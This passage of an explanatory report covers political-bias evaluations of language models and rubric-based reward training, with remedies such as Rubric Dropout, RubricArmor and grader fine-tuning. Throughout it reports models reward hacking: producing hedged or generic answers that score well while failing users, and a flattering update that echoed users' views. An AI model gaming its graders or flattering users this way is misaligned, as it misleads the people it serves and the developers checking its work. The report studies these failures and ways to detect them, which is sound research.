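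Some faults fit neither class. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was a consistent, easily named preference, but it didn't favour any party, product or model. Counting it as outright bias would mean counting a preference for bullet points too, and the distinction would no longer be useful. The habit also wasn't clearly behaviour that only looks good, since it became tiresome only through repetition.

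### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero either. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

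OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is hard to interpret because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%. The grader was also one of the models being tested, so some of the improvement could come from it favouring its own responses.

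In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reported a swap test of 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests to defend the Democratic and the Republican position on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader did not rank a Claude model first, which counts against a strong preference for its own family in this test. The grades were consistent across graders, though not necessarily right. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a subsample and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

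A separate measure was how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Anthropic later corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure from 28% to 35%. In May 2026, Phan and colleagues tested newer models with Anthropic's public dataset and their own measures. Tonal symmetry is the score for tone and framing, and helpfulness is the average score for directly answering politically charged requests.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's data) | Tonal symmetry | Helpfulness |
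|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |

Qwen3-14B, a small model, scored 82% for even-handedness but did worst on the other two measures. A model can therefore look even-handed on one test but slanted and unhelpful on another, although the tests use different prompts.

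### Could empty balance earn a high score?

The hedged answer to the tenant would probably do well on OpenAI's test because it doesn't dismiss or amplify her view, express an opinion, favour a side or refuse. The test covers only those five faults, so it doesn't penalise a lack of content. The answer would also count as acknowledging opposing views in Anthropic's test, which checks for words such as "however" and "although". Anthropic's main measure is harder to do well on this way because it requires helpful responses, but a grader could still judge two equally thin essays to be similar in depth.

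Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to reward character traits. One is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and the hedged answer fully satisfies it. Other traits involve explaining different perspectives with nuance, which the hedged answer only appears to do. The experts interviewed for *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) set a stricter standard, under which refusing to argue a requested perspective is a failure of neutrality and an appeal to nuance is acceptable only when the content really is complex.

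Phan and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in the system prompt about even-handedness that Anthropic gives Claude on its website. Adding this prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised tonal symmetry from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, mostly because fully helpful answers became partly helpful ones. A developer who measured only symmetry would have recorded a clear improvement.

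They expected the same problem in training, where rewarding symmetry alone pushes a model towards uniform caution. Their reward for open-ended questions therefore multiplies a factor for balance by one for helpfulness:

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and useful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but useful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
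| Strongly slanted but useful | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Without the helpfulness factor, a fence-sitting answer would score as high as the best one. With it, and with separate training on direct requests, Qwen3-14B's symmetry score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the training and GPT-5.5 graded the test. Balance and usefulness can therefore improve together, at least according to model judges. But Gemini also wrote the left- and right-leaning examples that defined the midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would learn any asymmetry in those examples as balance, so the training could introduce a political lean.

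People don't necessarily dislike balance. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model wrote them. The balanced answers gave each side's case in a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Approval from the two sides differed by less than five points on average, and people's approval of these answers was less than ten points below their approval of answers that took their own side. By contrast, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok.

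These balanced answers contained arguments, so their success doesn't show whether people would approve of the hedged answer to the tenant. Participants rated each answer right after reading it, when an empty one might still seem fair. They also saw only one answer per issue, so they couldn't notice what a better one would have included.

### Sorting the reported cases

| Case | Best description | What produced the score |
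|---|---|---|
| Medical advice trained on rubrics | Superficially good | An agent grader |
| Legal text without an answer | Superficially good | A formula |
| Claude's unfinished work | Superficially good | Unknown |
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Some of both | Several rewards, including user clicks |
| ChatGPT's creature metaphors | Neither | Undisclosed |
| Unequal treatment of matched political topics | Outright bias | Unknown |

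The GPT-4o update was superficially good, in that it appealed to some users at first, but it was also consistently biased towards whatever the user believed. A swap test that changed the user's stated opinion would have revealed that bias.

More of these cases involve behaviour that only looks good than outright bias, but they aren't a representative sample. They became known because a researcher had suitable data, users complained or the behaviour was funny. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that reported cases of models exploiting their tests don't show how common this is, and that a symptom alone doesn't identify its cause. The medical case is the only one in which an agent grader has been shown to be the cause. Without the others, the evidence would cover only one kind of training in one field, and the same training improved writing.

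### A study that would give rates

To estimate how often each outcome occurs, researchers would have to train models with many graders and look equally hard for both. The study could work as follows:

1. Assemble graders from many model families, with different prompts and rubrics for qualities such as balance, warmth and candour. Use each one to train models from at least two families, with several random seeds.
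2. Draw prompts from real use, and add extra ones on politics and products. Weight the results afterwards so that the extra prompts don't inflate the overall rates.
3. Show users answers from before and after training without saying which is which, and record their ratings.
4. Run swap tests on both the graders and the trained models.
5. Classify every change in behaviour by rules written before training begins.

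The swap tests need some precautions. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares a model's answers when two countries exchange roles. It uses a judge from a model family that isn't being tested, and a second judge repeats the scoring. Both judges also scored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, which changed the scores only slightly. Researchers should also vary the apparent politics of the person asking, since models may adapt to that. To measure family preference, they should compare different graders on the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did.

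For political questions, users' ratings can separate the two outcomes if researchers ask each person's position first, as Stray and colleagues did. These invented figures show how approval of answers about the rent cap might change:

| Answers | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Slanted after training | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 35 |
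| Empty after training | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A swap test would detect the slanted model, and the drop in approval from both sides would identify the empty one. Since immediate ratings may be too high, researchers could also ask people to state the best argument on each side, or ask them again after the vote whether the answer helped.

The coding scheme should describe faults precisely enough for different coders to agree. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives four flags for slanted answers: treating one position as the only defensible one, loaded framing, leaving out one side's facts, and moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. The study would also need a flag for empty claims of balance, a category for behaviour that is both slanted and empty, and another for behaviour that is neither, such as the goblins. People should do at least some of the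 coding, because model coders may share the graders' tastes. Human coders will often disagree, though. Two of Awuni and colleagues' raters reached the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs of answers.

Researchers would also have to set comparable thresholds for counting each problem. With thousands of swapped pairs, they could detect a bias too small for any user to notice, but they might miss a serious loss of usefulness because ratings are noisy. Outright bias would then look more common just because it is easier to detect. One remedy is to count either problem only if it lowers approval by a fixed amount, such as five points, among the users it affects.

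The number of graders limits precision more than the number of answers does. If 6 of 12 graders produced superficially good behaviour, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 25% to 75%. With 50 of 100 graders, it would run from about 40% to 60%. Graders built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so researchers would learn much less from a hundred graders that used different prompts on one model than from a hundred independent graders. There may not be a hundred independent model families, in which case the study could detect only a large difference between the two rates.

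## How can the failure be detected and reduced?

During training, a developer can't tell from the proxy score alone whether the model is still getting better. Five checks can help, and it makes sense to start with those that are easy enough to repeat often.

### A sequence of checks

The developer first chooses a reference judge and keeps it out of training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on scores from GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers every 20 steps. Claude cost about 20 times as much, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for every training answer. Whether the two scores rise or fall together matters more than the gap between them. If Claude scored every answer ten points too low, its scores would still rise as the answers improved. A constant bias therefore can't explain a reference score that falls while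 the grader's score rises. But this check misses any error that both judges make and, if they use the same rubric, anything the rubric leaves out.

The prompts for the check should come from outside the training set. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested their medical models on 1,000 conversations from a separate benchmark. Their science benchmark overlapped with the training data, so they reported results only for the 368 of its 703 prompts that training had not used. The check also needs a reference judge, because GPT-4o-mini's scores rose on the new medical prompts too, to 72%. The prompts also have to include enough users like the bookseller. If only five of a thousand new prompts came from such users, a model could fail all five and its average would hardly change.

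Next, judges compare answers from the trained and untrained models without the rubric. This can reveal a fault the rubric doesn't cover, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges' preference reversed. However, judges without a rubric may overlook omissions, and the result depends on their own priorities. They may also share a political lean, so the developer should run swap tests at this stage.

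Scoring the answers on criteria held out of training can catch some of the omissions. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. A developer with only one rubric could hold back a third of it, but rubrics often repeat themselves. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children get a certain elbow injury, had three criteria about the injury becoming less common after age five. If the developer trained on two of these and held back the third, the score on the third would probably rise with the other two and reveal little. Held-out criteria also miss any fault that their writers did not think of.

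Finally, the developer asks users to rate the results after they have acted on an answer. The teacher could report in October whether the advice had prepared her for the summer without pupils. The experiments on remedies described below did not include this check. The check is slow, and by October the developer may have replaced the model. It also misses people who never discover that something went wrong. And tutoring businesses fail for many reasons, so the developer would need to give the old and new models to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the groups' results.

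If the checks show a decline, the simplest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint. The developer should check often, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout is a small change to the reward, first published in August 2026. At every training step, the algorithm ignores a random part of each prompt's rubric and calculates the reward from the rest:

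$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $z_k$ and $w_k$ are the verdict on criterion $k$ and its weight, as in the ordinary rubric reward, and $m_k$ is 1 if the algorithm keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. The algorithm keeps at least three criteria and uses the same ones for every answer in a GRPO group, so that the scores are comparable. It selects again at the next step. The grader still checks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading.

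Dropping criteria at random is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward at every step. Suppose two answers each lead a third by four points, the first through one criterion worth four points and the second through four criteria worth one point each. If the algorithm drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average two points. But the first answer leads by either four points or nothing, while the second usually leads by one to three. The training signal in favour of an answer that depends on one criterion is therefore noisier. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and do not claim to have established it.

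They tracked four measurements:

1. the reference judge's score on prompts outside the training set;
2. the gap between the grader's score and the reference score on those prompts;
3. overclaiming, the share of criteria that the grader marks as met but the reference judge rejects;
4. the grader's score on the full training rubric, which would reveal whether dropout had merely slowed learning.

The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for Qwen3-8B, the largest model they trained. The last row gives the best reference score at any point in the run.

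| Measurement | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaiming | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Training score | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Best reference score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score and mainly slowed the decline that followed. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it dropped. A developer who trained on the full rubric and stopped at the best checkpoint would have had a science model that scored 67.5%, compared with 57.4% for one who used dropout and kept training. The 67.5% is probably a little too high, because it is the best of some 30 noisy scores, but not by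 ten points. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

Dropping too many criteria also lowers scores. In medicine, drop rates from 20% to 50% gave average scores above the full rubric's, but at 60% the score was half a point lower, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ scored 27.0%, which was worse than the unchanged rubric.

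The medical gains may be due to chance. With a 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the reference score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1%. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although nobody repeated that run either.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested a version for repetitive rubrics, called Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. If the algorithm drops three equivalent criteria separately, each with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight, whereas as a group they disappear half the time. In their comparisons, Block Dropout raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful, since an earlier pair of runs with the same model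 favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

Neither version would help with the teacher's two answers. Her rubric has only four criteria, so the algorithm could drop at most one. The generic answer meets all four, so it would get full marks whichever criteria remained. The training rubrics in these experiments averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science, so dropout has a much better chance of working there.

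### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor, published in October 2026 by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for gaps in a rubric before training begins. A language model writes a first rubric for the prompt, and the system then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker, which is also a language model, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the user, and describes its fault.
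2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't have the rubric, checks that the fault is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair agent changes the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The system keeps the change if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves.

It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. For the teacher's prompt, the attacker might write the generic answer, with its praise and business plan. The quality judge could confirm that the answer ignores her savings and the summer gap. The repair agent might then change "names a weakness" to "names a weakness that follows from her savings, her number of pupils or the date she leaves".

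Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, counting how often the better answer scored higher, with half credit for a tie. RubricArmor averaged 77.09%, against 73.97% for the best other method and 70.11% for a rubric that a model wrote in one attempt. Most of the sets cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code or safety, so they don't test tact or candour much. On a set of chat answers, RubricArmor scored 68.48% and the one-attempt rubric 64.38%.

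Writing out the bad answers seems to contribute to the improvement. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.80% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, since the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

They then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests, using rubrics from each method. RubricArmor scored highest in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including all those where the measure corrects for length or formatting. It lost the other two narrowly, but its own lead was often small too. On the length-corrected measure for Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor scored 42.43, compared with 42.15 for the best other method and 39.95 for the untrained model.

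This is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not report how a reference score changed during training, so it is unclear whether their models' score would have declined later or less steeply than that of others. The test judge, GPT-4.1, is also closely related to the training grader, GPT-4.1-mini. The models did improve on a medical benchmark that was not used in training and had criteria written by physicians, but GPT-4.1 graded that too.

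The same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer. If it doesn't detect that a softened warning could mislead the man with epilepsy, it is unlikely to test the rubric with such a warning, or to confirm the fault if it does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric. The search also looks only for bad answers that get full marks, not for good answers that get low marks, such as the honest reply to the joiner.

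### Updating the grader as the model changes

A rubric repaired before training still can't cover every answer that training will produce. Ye and Benton's method (May 2026) collects new expert feedback during training and uses it to update the grader.

In one set of experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned a first experiment for each. In both, the grader was based on the model being trained. The "expert" was a stronger model rather than a human (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans). It wrote a critique of each answer and scored it from 0 to 100.

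Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took around 100,000 expert gradings. Ye and Benton treated this as the attainable gain and measured how much of it each cheaper method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Each $S$ is the average score the expert gives the model after training with the cheaper method, before training, or after training on the expert's own scores.

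| Training score | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with updated rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on written feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The weak grader alone therefore improved the stories by about three points and the plans by about seven. Over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. The figures of 8% and 39% are also generous, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find when the decline began and took the checkpoint before it. A developer without an expert would probably have trained for too long.

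To update a rubric, the expert model studied ten answers, along with its own grades and the weak grader's, and wrote new instructions for the weak grader. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 such rubrics at a time and kept the three whose grades best matched the expert's on other answers. The first update helped with the stories, but later ones added little. For Haiku, updated rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Showing the grader a few examples of expert grading was mostly ineffective too, except when the examples were chosen separately for each story prompt, which also recovered about 35%. Instructions in a prompt apparently can't change a grader's judgement enough once training has exposed its weaknesses.

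Fine-tuning changes the grader itself. The expert first graded several thousand answers from the untrained model, and the grader learned to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded new answers from the model in training, and the grader learned from those as well. For stories, the version with the fewest expert gradings used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 in each later round. If a person needed ten minutes per story, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours, so the method takes less expert time than direct supervision but still a lot.

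A further test shows why the feedback has to be new. Ye and Benton used graders from successive rounds to train separate models from the beginning. The models trained with the second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gain, but the one trained with the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's answers, did not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early answers, so checking them before training would not have shown which was best.

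Written feedback also worked much better than scores alone. A grader trained to predict only the expert's score led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, although it had as much data as the version that recovered the full gain. A score of 40 for a story could mean that the plot made no sense, the language was full of clichés or the ending was weak. If low-scoring stories tended to be long, the grader might learn to penalise length instead of the actual fault. A critique names the fault, so the grader can check for it in a story of any length.

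However, the grader that predicted scores also differed in giving a number without first writing a critique, which could explain some of its weakness. A separate experiment supports the explanation that the words mattered. The expert's critiques were as useful without scores as with them, recovering about 80% in both cases.

These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. A score of 100% means only that the expert rated the model's output as highly as that of a model trained directly on the expert's scores. If Claude Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of story, the fine-tuned grader would learn to do the same, and the final evaluation would still give those stories high scores.

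### The reference judge is also a proxy

Every reference judge, whether a model or a panel, has this problem. A critic could object that the checks replace one imperfect score with another, and that a rising reference score is no better evidence than a rising proxy score.

One reply is that training favours answers that the grader overrates, but has no particular tendency to favour answers that the reference judge overrates, provided that the two make independent errors. Using the reference judge to choose the best of 30 checkpoints also exploits its errors far less than training on more than 100,000 scored answers exploits the grader's. And people can check the reference judge from time to time on a sample of recent answers, even though they couldn't grade every answer in training.

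Checking a grader against a reference judge is less reliable if the two share blind spots. If both overrate softened warnings, training on the grader will raise both scores as the warnings get softer. With no drop in the reference score, the developer would mistake the change for an improvement.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth, when $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

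$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed about many of the pairs.

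More capable judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time will both be wrong on almost 5% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel also came from three companies, acknowledge that it may share blind spots with the graders it was checking, even though it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another in similar tests.

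Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies without the others. On a set of pairs about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which errors the judges share and to choose a voting method.

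Clearer instructions may not remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge, whose developer warns that it may read negation and the scope of a criterion too literally. Language models explicitly told to pay attention to both still made nearly all of the errors that judge had made confidently. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this overlap.

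The developer can check factual claims against evidence from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a system that identifies "accept" verdicts with a high risk of shared error and sends those claims to be checked against evidence. There is no such evidence for whether an answer was candid enough, so people have to check the judges.

Human checks should include answers that every judge liked. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on about 29 of them. A team that reviewed only the disputed pairs would have missed all of these errors. Human checks also have limits, because a reviewer may enjoy the same flattery as the user. Once a developer fine-tunes the grader on the reference judge's feedback, as in Ye and Benton's method, that judge is no longer independent of training. The developer then needs a different judge, or people, to check whether the model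 has improved.

### Costs, and what each remedy can fix

The best remedy depends on whether the rubric lacks a criterion, gives a criterion the wrong weight or contains one that the grader misreads.

| Remedy | Missing criterion | Wrong weight | Misreading | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader | No | No | Fewer errors | Higher price for every answer in training |
| Rubric Dropout | No | No | Slows the model's use of them | Almost none |
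| RubricArmor | Yes, if the attacker finds the gap | Seldom | Some, through clearer wording | Several rounds of model calls per prompt, before training |
| Updated rubrics | Partly | Partly | Partly | About 3,000 expert gradings in the story experiment |
| Grader fine-tuned on written feedback | Yes, if the expert notices the fault | Yes, if the expert notices the fault | Yes, if the expert notices the fault | Thousands of expert gradings, with more in every round |

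Protocol-level rubrics mainly address wrongly weighted criteria, because they stop credit for minor points within a group from making up for a serious failure. Removing a reward that causes a habit may do little harm, as when OpenAI withdrew the one that favoured creature words, but users may already have the model by the time the developer finds the cause.

RubricArmor changes the rubric before training and Rubric Dropout changes how training uses it, so the two should work together, though neither study tested the combination. Both would probably be cheaper than fine-tuning a grader, and a developer could reserve expert time for checking the results.

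RubricArmor could add the requirement missing for the teacher, that feedback address her circumstances. A stronger grader may be enough for the man with epilepsy if it distinguishes a clear warning from a passing mention. The bookseller is harder to help because he and the teacher need different weights. A fine-tuned grader could learn to treat them differently, but only if the expert's feedback covers people in his position. Ye and Benton chose answers for feedback at random by default. Their updated rubrics were no better when they instead chose answers on which the grader seemed uncertain or disagreed with the expert. If people like the bookseller are rare, a developer would have to search for their messages.
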